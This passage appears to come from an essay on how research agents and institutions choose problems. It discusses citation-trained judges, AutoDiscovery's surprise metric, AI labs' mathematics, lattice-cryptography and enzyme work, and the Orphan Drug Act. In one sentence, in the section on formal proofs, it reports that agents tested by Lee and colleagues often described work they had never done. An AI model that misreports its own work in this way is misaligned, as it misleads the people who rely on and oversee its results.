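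Tong and colleagues agree that citations are imperfect and that some papers become influential only after years of neglect. Their main reply is that what the judge has learned transfers to other measures and fields:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores, which track online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
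| Citations of biology papers on bioRxiv, another archive | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

A judge trained on computer science alone also improved in mathematics, physics and the remaining fields. The gains remained in comparisons between papers linked to the same academic, so the judge isn't just recognising the work of famous people.

This is decent evidence that the judge has learned something general about what researchers like. It doesn't answer the objection about social value, because reviews, online attention and citations are all forms of approval or attention. None of the tests measured whether anyone's health improved or anyone outside research used the result.

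The transfer to peer review may also be weaker than it looks. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, tested the judge alongside 22 other evaluators. It came first on pairs that differed in citations, with 60.6%, but scored only 51.6% on pairs that differed in peer review, where guessing gives 50%. Tong and colleagues had taken their ICLR pairs from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of submissions, which are easy to tell apart. Xin and colleagues used closer pairs and rewrote each paper as a research plan. An abstract usually reports what a study found, which an agent choosing a problem can't know yet, so the plans are closer to the real task. (They were also promoting a rival judge, trained on reviews, citations and synthetic comparisons, and plans were an unfamiliar format for the citation judge.)

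Other groups have changed the training target. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, argue that a judge trained to compare papers with different goals can learn to respond to topic popularity or the phrasing of results. Their model receives a research goal and a paper's idea, and predicts which of five levels of citations per year the paper reached. They then train a generator to propose highly rated ideas for a given goal. The generator can't as easily raise its score by switching to a fashionable topic, but only because someone else has already chosen the goal.

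*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses benchmark results instead of citations. Its model predicts which of two methods will score better on a particular benchmark, and was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. This is closer to estimating p, the probability of success, and could prevent many wasted experiments. It doesn't assess whether the benchmark measures anything people need.

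### Searching for surprise

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, took a different approach with AutoDiscovery, a system that is given a dataset but no research question. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes how language-model agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data and interpret the result. The system then builds on the hypotheses whose results were surprising to the model.

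It calculates surprise as follows:

1. Before any analysis, the model answers n times whether the hypothesis is true. Call the number of "true" answers k.
2. The system represents the model's initial belief as Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), a probability distribution over how likely the data are to support the hypothesis.
3. The model sees the results and answers n more times, with m "true" answers. The updated belief is Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m).
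4. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated belief from the initial one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
5. The surprise counts only if the average belief reaches or crosses 50%.

Suppose the model answers ten times before the analysis and ten times after it, and the number of "true" answers rises from 2 to 9. Its average belief rises from 25% to 55%, so the hypothesis counts as surprising, with a divergence of about 2.4. If the number of "true" answers instead rises from 8 to 10, the average belief rises from 75% to 86% and the surprise is zero.

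The rule can miss an almost complete change in the model's answers. If none of the ten original answers are "true" but nine of the ten new ones are, the average only reaches 45%, because the updated belief still includes the original answers. The system then records no surprise.

AutoDiscovery decides where to look next using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It returns often to lines of inquiry that have produced surprises but keeps trying those it has rarely visited. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods.

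Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with postgraduate science or engineering degrees to rate hypotheses. About 67% of those that AutoDiscovery selected as surprising surprised the raters too. The figure was 11% when the reward came from asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, rather than from AutoDiscovery's calculation.

The raters found AutoDiscovery's hypotheses about as useful as those produced with the three alternative rewards, with an average utility score of 0.79 compared with 0.78 to 0.80. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that utility is too subjective to measure well this way. Surprise may also be a poor guide to usefulness. Either way, the study gives no reason to expect that an agent maximising surprise will find more useful results.

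### What clinicians found in the output

Doctors at Providence, a US hospital group, worked with Ai2 to run AutoDiscovery on records from 1,097 breast cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public dataset. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues report two runs that used a simpler measure of surprise, the change in the model's average belief.

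In the first run, the system had only basic information about the data. It tested 100 hypotheses at about $0.19 each, and 27 became more believable after the analysis. The team judged none of them clinically useful. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) similarly says that some hypotheses looked surprising statistically but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context.

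A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing notes of up to 47 words on 26 of the hypotheses. The team gave these notes to the system for a second run of 500 hypotheses. This time, 13 gained more than 20 percentage points in belief. The third on that list was that invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer, has higher activity in two immune checkpoint genes than the more common ductal type. Some immunotherapies block the proteins these genes produce, so the finding might matter for treatment.

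Lobular cancer was a good subject to study. It makes up about 15% of US breast cancer diagnoses (Ai2, 2026), but a review that Majumder and colleagues cite found that 39 of 93 later-stage breast cancer trials had excluded it and only three had analysed it separately. However, the team was already particularly interested in lobular cancer, so the system doesn't deserve all the credit for choosing it.

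The follow-up evidence is suggestive. In a second dataset, both genes were slightly more active in 74 lobular tumours than in 696 ductal ones, with median readings of 5.54 versus 5.48 for one gene and 5.51 versus 5.45 for the other. The team then found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in healthy breast tissue. That comparison shows immune activity in lobular tumours, but not whether they have more of it than ductal tumours. Earlier studies had also pointed to stronger immune responses in lobular cancer. According to GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, the researchers cautioned that their findings don't prove immunotherapy would work.

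The second run was also five times as large as the first, so some of the improvement may have come from testing more hypotheses. At $0.19 each, the first 100 hypotheses cost about $19, while the review took a specialist half a working day, so C in the ranking formula would consist mostly of the specialist's time. The notes also included an opinion about what would matter to a patient, which surprise alone doesn't capture.

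### Where experts and AI agree

An AI system might be able to supply that opinion itself if its judgement of importance matched experts' judgement. *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and expert judgement by drawing up lists of the top scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the top questions for 2026. For each list, six language models proposed 600 candidates and voted to keep 100. A panel of 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents cut these to 30. Ten professors and 30 AI agents then cast ten votes each, and a professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's.

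Zhao and colleagues measured how much the professors and the agents disagreed in their votes on artificial intelligence research. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups spread their votes identically and grows as the patterns diverge. The distance was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for future questions. Both groups gave the most votes to the same breakthrough, which concerned reasoning that emerges from reinforcement learning. The most striking disagreement was over the question of how to build evaluation standards that capture whether AI is reliable in the real world, which received votes from seven of the ten professors and none of the 30 agents.

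Agreement may be higher on past achievements because the models have read what people said about them, but the evidence for this difference is thin. The panel had only ten professors, and there was no second panel to show how much professors disagree with one another. In the earlier round with graduate students, the pattern was slightly reversed, at 0.394 for breakthroughs and 0.370 for questions. All the voting agents ran on GPT-5, so their 30 votes were closer to one model's opinion repeated than to 30 independent judgements.

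The vote on evaluation standards is still a useful warning about letting agents decide alone. A funder who had done so would have dropped a question that most of the professors considered important. The section on who sets the agenda discusses whose judgement should prevail when agents and professors disagree.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Zhao and colleagues describe their lists as "strategic compass points" for researchers and policymakers. If people follow the lists, they will do more work on the listed questions in 2026, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

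The philosopher Khosrowi argues in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that this problem affects any system that predicts or recommends research. Some predictions help bring about what they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will run short of money leads customers to withdraw their savings. Others make what they predict less likely, as when a forecast of many infections makes people more careful. Scientists could likewise join a topic that a system recommends, or avoid it because they expect too much competition.

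Khosrowi distinguishes five possible effects. A system could speed up worthwhile work that people would have done anyway, or lead them to worthwhile work they would have missed. It could draw them into projects that are not worth doing, or away from good projects. It could also stop them from wasting effort on bad projects.

Once people use the system, developers can't tell these effects apart by measuring its accuracy. They usually test predictions on research that has already happened, which the predictions could not have influenced, so high accuracy shows that the system has learned something about how scientists choose problems or about the world they study. When the system is in use, its predictions might be accurate only because scientists follow them.

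The citation judge could become part of such a loop if many laboratories used it to choose projects and then cited one another's papers. The topics it favoured would collect more citations, its measured accuracy would rise, and its developers could train the next version on those citations. Nobody has observed this, and Khosrowi accepts that the adoption of such systems is still largely speculative. But a small preference shared by many laboratories would be enough to start the loop, even if none of them trusted the judge blindly.

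Human forecasts have the same effect. Funders publish lists of priorities because they want scientists to follow them. Khosrowi does not object to influence as such, since a recommendation that changed nothing would be useless. But it is hard to tell whether the influence was good, because nobody can see what the same scientists would have studied without it.

A funder could measure how much the system influences applicants' choice of problems by giving its recommendations to a random half of them and comparing what the two groups go on to study. To learn whether the recommendations lead to better choices, the funder would also need a measure of success other than the one the system predicts, so a trial of the citation judge should not use citations as its main result.

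## What AI laboratories worked on in 2026: mathematics, cryptography and molecular biology

The best-known AI research of 2026 came from the companies that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have models that nobody else can use, and they pay for the computing, so their staff decide what those models work on first. Neither company has published a ranking of problems by expected benefit, but they give reasons for their choices in their announcements. In mathematics, where the results were most dramatic, the main reason was to test the model.

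### Who chose the mathematics problems

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's team picked the problem, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that they gave the model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" to see whether advanced models could contribute to frontier research.

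OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, likewise explains that the company evaluates models on open research problems during development. It presents ten results, each of which solves or makes substantial progress on a "long-standing" problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, from September, presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and was one of a few problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

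The October release was much broader. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and on October 6 published 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro and states that the purpose was to evaluate models so that the company can develop research tools faster. It gives no criterion for choosing the 4,000 problems.

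A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which recommends that laboratories document how they chose their problems and how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. OpenAI published the number of attempts but not how it chose the problems. AGMAI has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, but it takes no payment and has no power over any company's decisions.

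The October success rate was about 9%, while OpenAI had earlier announced 45%, as Leech and colleagues point out. The second list may have been harder, or OpenAI may have picked the first to suit the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing how it compiled the lists.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost about the same, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI could afford that, so it had little need to rank the problems. As the first section described, trying everything can be more sensible than choosing in this situation. But someone still had to decide to limit the run to open problems in mathematics.

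### Lists and automatic checks

Open mathematical problems suit these systems partly because mathematicians have already framed them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, found that Erdős had left some of them ambiguous, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. He hoped that modern techniques would clear up the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", although in some cases someone had rediscovered an old solution. A laboratory can copy an entry from a list like this into a prompt, and the laboratory will learn something from the answer even if nobody needs the theorem.

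The other attraction is that solutions can be checked. Epoch AI, a research institute, accepts a problem into its *FrontierMath* collection only if a computer program can check proposed solutions. It also asks contributors to rate how notable a solution would be and to estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried to find one. The institute sells access to the checking programs.

One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid with 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In symbols:

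H × Hᵀ = 668 × I

Here Hᵀ is the grid with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nobody had found such a grid when Epoch AI listed the problem. But a laptop can check a proposed grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, so a model can propose any number of grids without anyone having to check the bad ones by hand.

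Most theorems have no answer of this kind, and the alternative is a formal proof. The model or a person rewrites the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Someone then has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This can be quick, since the statement of one of the most important October results is nine lines long. After that, readers don't have to trust the model's account of its work, because Lean rejects a proof with an invented step. This matters because the agents that Lee and colleagues tested often described work they had never done.

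A proof in ordinary prose takes far longer to check, since an expert has to read it. A proposed drug takes longer still.

### Did ease of checking set the order?

Ease of checking, rather than social value, plausibly explains why the laboratories worked on mathematics before medicine. It explains their choice of problems within mathematics much less well.

Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so OpenAI would have held back more than half of the release if it had required automatic checking. One paper, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, runs to 62 pages and relies on two other new results from the same release. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

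Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. The share would probably be higher if laboratories cared mainly about how easily results can be checked, because a single number can disprove a claim about all numbers, and checking that number is often easy. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

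Both figures count problems that models solved, so they depend on what the models could do as well as what people asked them to do. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve would be better evidence.

The laboratories' choices match the fame of the problems more closely. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes alone. In October the company also departed from its standard procedure to work on the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved a weaker result, that none of them lie in a quarter of the strip where they could be. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis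 with internal Claude models. These are about the most famous problems in mathematics, and the laboratories used far more than three hours of computing on them.

djbinder's count points the same way. The method was to rank open problems by how often papers mention them and then see which had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. No single year before had seen more than four. The top 100 did better than OpenAI's 4,000 as a group, of which the model made progress on 9%. That is a loose comparison, because djbinder's count covers every laboratory and a longer period. Still, it is what one would expect if famous problems received extra effort.

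The ranking measures attention among mathematicians, as citations do, and is very little help in working out who else benefits. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the zeta result as "none" because, although it removes chance from some algorithms, the versions that rely on chance are already fast. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he thinks people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics helps the rest of science advance. He argues that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 cases, they would put them to many uses, some of them practical.

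That is a fair defence of mathematics in general, but it is not a reason to choose one open problem over another, or over a problem in medicine.

OpenAI's own defence doesn't depend on the theorems being useful. If the aim is to build better tools for scientists, then the benefit, B in the ranking formula, comes from learning what the model can do, and one hard problem will serve about as well as another. This is reasonable, but it doesn't easily explain why a company would spend millions on a single famous problem when it can measure a model with cheap ones. Publicity might explain the spending. AGMAI urged laboratories not to use mathematical results to market their models.

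### The mathematicians' objections

The lists were written for other purposes. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, argues that the trouble started before AI. She criticises her profession for making heroes of people with technical prowess and many publications, and for being amused or even flattered when a foundation put a price on a few problems. On this account, the laboratories adopted a measure of success that mathematicians had already allowed to go wrong.

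More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds this complaint silly, and imagines the English mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange identities.

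Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. A more sensible complaint is that the laboratories' choices use up other people's time. AGMAI, which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, calls for laboratories to fund the work of understanding results that no human yet understands, and for mathematicians to direct that work. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences. The ranking formula should count this time in C, because if several experts spend weeks reading a proof, their time far exceeds the three hours of computing that produced it.

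AGMAI also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying it needs the tests to develop its tools.

### An enzyme system with an unknown function

For its main project in molecular biology, Anthropic formed a life sciences group with its own laboratory in spring 2026 to search DNA datasets for families of proteins that nobody had characterised. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced an early result from a system of about 950 Claude agents. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of modern gene editing.

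Anthropic's scientists chose the field, the type of data and the kind of discovery they wanted, and agents did the searching. The company says the scientists gave only "high-level direction" after making those choices. The search depends on large public datasets, as does much of the work in the second section.

Anthropic justifies its choice of area with historical examples. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences, launched the biotechnology industry. An enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring made possible the method of copying DNA that much of modern diagnostics relies on. CRISPR itself was first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. This comes closer to an argument from social value than anything in OpenAI's announcements about mathematics. But the examples are all successes, and estimating p, the chance that an oddity like this leads to something useful,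 would also require knowing how many of the oddities biologists have noticed led nowhere.

Checking is harder here than in mathematics because there is no equivalent of Lean for finding out what the enzymes do. Other biologists can use a computer to look for the repeats in the same sequences fairly quickly, but finding out the enzymes' function takes experiments, which Anthropic built its laboratory to run. The system's function was still unknown when Anthropic made the announcement. The agents had found something that looked interesting, but the slow work of showing whether it was useful was still to come.

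The project is also evidence that AI laboratories sometimes pursue work that is not easy to check. Anthropic paid for laboratory benches and biologists when it could have stayed with software.

Another Anthropic project is less glamorous but more clearly useful. The company had let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on designing small proteins that attach to particular molecules, and recognised that most protein designers could not afford this. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude then rewrote more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design such molecules. In just under four weeks it made them about four times faster on average, and Anthropic is giving the code away. The speedup is easy to measure, and every laboratory that uses these models saves money. Projects like this, which are both easy to check and socially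 valuable, are a reasonable place for an operator to start.

### When to hold back

Mathematics that looks harmless can do damage in cryptography. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is based on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the results that OpenAI reported for GPT-6-Astra in September already included work on lattices, alongside geometry and combinatorics.

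On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. The results came from an internal Claude model, and all the proofs were checked in Lean. One paper contains a new attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, as The Record (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption.

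Unpublished work caused more alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about other weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg (2026) summarised the story in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies replied on December 5 with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

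Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants careful disclosure but thinks no one can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories.

Her argument depends on N, the chance that nobody else would solve the problem soon. A high N is a reason to work on a harmless theorem, but it is also a reason to keep quiet about a weakness in encryption that people rely on, since attackers probably wouldn't find it without help. If N is low, they may find it anyway, and secrecy mainly deprives defenders of time they need to prepare. Goldwasser is in effect betting that N is low. The companies' unreleased models may put them some months ahead, which slightly favours the agency's request, but replacing encryption in banks, phones and government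 systems takes years.

A pause would also prevent reassuring results. Three of Anthropic's four papers supported the security of lattice systems, and nobody can sort such projects in advance, because a study of whether a system is secure may find that it is or that it isn't. A ban on the whole subject is therefore a poor rule. Restricting who sees a dangerous result, and first warning the people who can fix the problem, does less harm to defensive research. But when an agent already knows of a weakness and the next project is to turn it into a working tool, the likely result is known, and an operator can reasonably refuse to pursue it.

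The ranking formula multiplies the benefit by the chance of success and assumes that the benefit is positive, so a result that affects a billion people scores highly even if it harms them. AGMAI's recommendations, which it wrote with ordinary mathematics in mind, have a similar gap. AGMAI asks laboratories to release significant results "as soon as possible", along with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. That is good advice for most theorems, but releasing a flaw in encryption this way would give attackers the method as well as the result. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that mathematical discoveries can have a wide range of applications, and that responsible deployment therefore matters beyond mathematics.

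A selection objective for research agents therefore needs more than a ranking of problems. It also needs rules for which projects to refuse, which results to hold back, and whom to tell first. The operator has to write these rules before the work begins, because nobody will read each result as it arrives in a run of 4,000 problems, and a result about lattices may look much like the others.

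## The Orphan Drug Act: paying firms to study rare diseases

Drug companies, like AI companies, mostly choose their own research problems, and they tend to choose diseases with many paying patients. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers them money to study rare diseases instead. A drug for a rare disease is called an orphan drug if it qualifies for the Act's incentives.

*The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) explains that developing a drug costs about as much for a small market as for a large one, so a firm may never earn its money back on a drug for a rare disease. In the decade before the Act, firms brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to the US market. Some firms had promising drugs but no commercial reason to test them.

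### What the law offers

A firm first asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its drug as an orphan. It has to show that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States and give some evidence that the drug might work. The firm can then receive:

- a tax credit on the cost of clinical trials, which was 50% until Congress cut it to 25% in 2017
- seven years of market exclusivity from the day of approval, during which the FDA cannot approve another company's version of the same drug for the same use
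- a waiver of the FDA's application fee, which can exceed $3 million according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*
- a chance at federal research grants.

The original Act had no patient threshold. A firm had to show that it could not reasonably expect to recover its costs from US sales, which is close to the question that matters. But proving that a drug would lose money was difficult and costly, and firms barely responded. In 1984 Congress added the 200,000 threshold, which is much easier to check. Government inspectors later called it "an arbitrary ceiling" based on estimates of how many Americans had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. (Firms can still use the old test for more common diseases.)

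### A worked example

The incentives work by changing a firm's expected profit:

expected profit = p × R − (1 − k) × T

p is the chance of approval, R is what the drug earns over its life if the FDA approves it, T is the cost of the trials, and k is the share of that cost the tax credit covers. The table shows the expected profit, in millions of dollars, for three hypothetical drugs that differ only in R. Each has trials that cost $60 million and a one in four chance of approval.

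| Earnings if approved | No credit | 25% credit | 50% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −55 | −40 | −25 |
| 200 | −10 | +5 | +20 |
| 400 | +40 | +55 | +70 |

The credit changes the firm's decision only for the second drug. The first loses money even when the government covers half the trial costs. The third was worth developing without help, so the credit is a gift to the firm. The 2017 cut matters most for drugs near the margin. One that would earn $150 million if approved has an expected profit of $7.5 million with the old credit and an expected loss of $7.5 million with the new one. (Ordinary income tax would shrink all these figures in proportion, since firms can deduct the trial costs that the credit doesn't cover.)

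Exclusivity raises R instead. If the second drug's exclusivity would outlast its patent by two years, and each of those years brings in an extra $20 million, the expected profit rises by a quarter of $40 million, or $10 million. If the patent lasts longer, as is now normal, exclusivity usually adds little. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which only 18% of orphan drugs approved from 2005 to 2014 had exclusivity that outlasted all their patents, down from 50% of those approved from 1985 to 1994.

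### Did firms run more trials?

Firms respond to expected profits. Bagley and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including Acemoglu and Linn's 2004 paper on market size and drug innovation. It is harder to show how much difference this law made.

*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases with those for 148 somewhat more common diseases that did not qualify for the Act's incentives. The diseases came from a patient organisation's list that has hardly changed since the 1980s, so it left out any that firms had since redefined to qualify. New trials rose from an average of 11 a year before 1984 to 72 a year from then on for the rare diseases, and from 19 to 70 for the more common ones. Using a statistical model, Yin estimated the extra increase for rare diseases at 68%.

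But Yin had only three years of data from before the threshold, and trials for rare diseases were already growing faster in those years, from 7 to 16, compared with 15 to 24 for the comparison group. Some of the 68% may be that trend continuing.

A second test doesn't depend on the early trend. Six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, passed 200,000 patients during the study period and stopped qualifying. New trials for them then fell by about 30% relative to similar diseases.

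The effect was also strongest in the first three years, when new trials for rare diseases nearly tripled relative to the comparison group. It then fell by more than half. Among diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, most of the extra trials came early, which suggests that firms were testing drugs they already had. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) likewise concludes that the Act had a lasting effect only for the more common rare diseases. This fits the worked example, in which a tax credit cannot make a drug with almost no revenue worth developing. But the more common group in the 2006 paper contained only nine diseases, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

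If the Act made a large difference to patients, doctors might write noticeably more prescriptions for diseases just below its threshold of 200,000 patients than for those just above it. Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, found no significant jump in prescriptions at the threshold. That counts against a large effect near the threshold, but we can infer little from it about diseases with only 5,000 patients.

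Supporters of the Act also cite deaths prevented. The Pacific Research Institute (2017), a think tank, quotes an estimate by the economist Frank Lichtenberg that each additional orphan approval prevents 211 deaths in the following year and 499 in the long run. On that basis, the first 216 orphan drugs would eventually prevent about 108,000 deaths. That total includes drugs that firms would have developed without the Act, so it doesn't measure the effect of the Act itself.

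### Which diseases got the drugs

In *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, Fermaglich and Miller (2023) counted every orphan drug designation from 1983 to 2022. Both work in the FDA office that runs the programme. The FDA granted 6,340 designations for 1,079 diseases, and 882 of them led to at least one approval, covering 392 diseases. By 2022, drugs for rare diseases made up 49% of new drugs the FDA approved.

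Only about 5% of the 7,000 to 10,000 rare diseases that researchers have identified have an approved drug. The share of patients with a treatment is probably higher, because firms have a reason to start with the diseases that have the most patients, but Fermaglich and Miller leave that calculation to future research. They also note that some approved drugs neither cure nor slow the disease.

Firms concentrated on a small number of diseases, with 54 accounting for nearly half of all designations. Cancers made up 38% of designations, which Fermaglich and Miller attribute to scientific progress and heavy public investment in cancer research. Pancreatic cancer alone had 185, only four of which had led to an approval, while 442 diseases had one each. The second section described research agents crowding around subjects with plenty of data, and drug companies seem to do something similar when the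 subsidy is the same for every rare disease.

More recent figures show the same tendency. In 2025 the FDA granted 389 designations for 195 conditions. Zheng, Wagner and Campbell, in *Clinical Development Landscape and Characteristics of Rare Diseases in the U.S*, looked at the 328 designations for treatments the FDA had not yet approved, which covered 159 conditions. Of these designations, 88 went to the 67 conditions with no approved therapy. The other 240, nearly three-quarters, went to conditions that already had an approved drug, although in some cases that drug treated only a side effect.

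### Drugs that firms would have made anyway

Bagley and colleagues argue that the Act increasingly pays for drugs that firms would have developed without it. Their main evidence is the high price of orphan drugs. The median in 2015 was nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Kalydeco, for example, treats people with a mutation found in 4 to 5% of the about 30,000 cystic fibrosis patients in the United States. Its maker, Vertex, reported $700 million in revenue from it in 2016.

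Orphan drugs also face weak competition. Of those approved between 1984 and 2011, 27% had a generic competitor by the end of 2017, compared with 50% of other drugs. Generic manufacturers have little reason to enter a tiny market, so the original firm can keep its monopoly long after its legal protection ends. Trials for orphan drugs also enrol about a third as many patients on average as trials for other drugs, which lowers costs. In the worked example, many orphan drugs have in effect moved from the second row to the third. The tax credits cost the US government an estimated $2.3 billion in 2017.

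This is good evidence that some orphan drugs need no help, but it doesn't show how many. Prices are known only for the drugs that firms chose to develop, and firms choose drugs they can sell at high prices. Bagley and colleagues accept that there would be fewer orphan drugs without special treatment, and that researchers have struggled to estimate how many fewer.

Fermaglich and Miller reply to a related complaint, that orphan drugs draw research money away from common diseases. They argue that patients need more drug development because so few rare diseases have treatments. Saltonstall, Ross and Kim (2024) also stress this unmet need, and describe the Act as one of the most important and successful US laws for stimulating innovation in the life sciences. The need is real, but it doesn't answer Bagley and colleagues' complaint. The FDA has already approved 19 orphan drugs for multiple myeloma,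 a blood cancer, and subsidising another doesn't help patients with a disease that no firm has studied.

A better defence is that the rule is simple. To find the drugs that need help, the FDA would have to forecast the costs and sales of each one, and firms would have good reason to exaggerate their costs. Congress tried something like this in 1983 with poor results. Bagley and colleagues think better forecasting tools now exist, but they also suggest correcting mistakes afterwards. A firm would state its expected revenue when it applied, and repay the tax credit if the drug earned more than that. Japan already makes firms repay research subsidies for drugs with annual sales above 100 million yen. Firms would keep the credit on drugs that sell badly, so it would still protect them from the risk that deters them.

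### Redrawing the disease

A firm can also qualify by defining a disease narrowly. It tests a drug on a small group of patients with a common disease, such as those at a late stage, and wins approval for that group alone. Doctors may then legally prescribe the drug to anyone else with the disease, which is called off-label use. *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?* (Herder, 2017) notes that commentators have long worried about this "salami slicing".

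Narrow disease definitions can also be good science, because a drug may work only in patients with a particular mutation. Yin's 2006 paper looked for evidence that would distinguish this explanation from firms narrowing definitions to get the tax credit. A firm gains no extra credit by dividing a disease that is already rare. It gains most by dividing a disease slightly above the threshold for rarity. Dividing a very common disease benefits it less, because the law restricts how it can advertise off-label uses.

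Several results fitted the tax explanation:

- After diseases outgrew the threshold, trials for narrow subgroups of them rose by 285%.
- Among diseases that had never qualified, trials for subgroups rose far more for those with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than for more common ones.
- Doctors prescribed drugs approved for subgroups of common diseases 319% more often than drugs for traditional rare diseases with the same number of eligible patients.
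- The subgroup drugs were also less likely to be new molecules.

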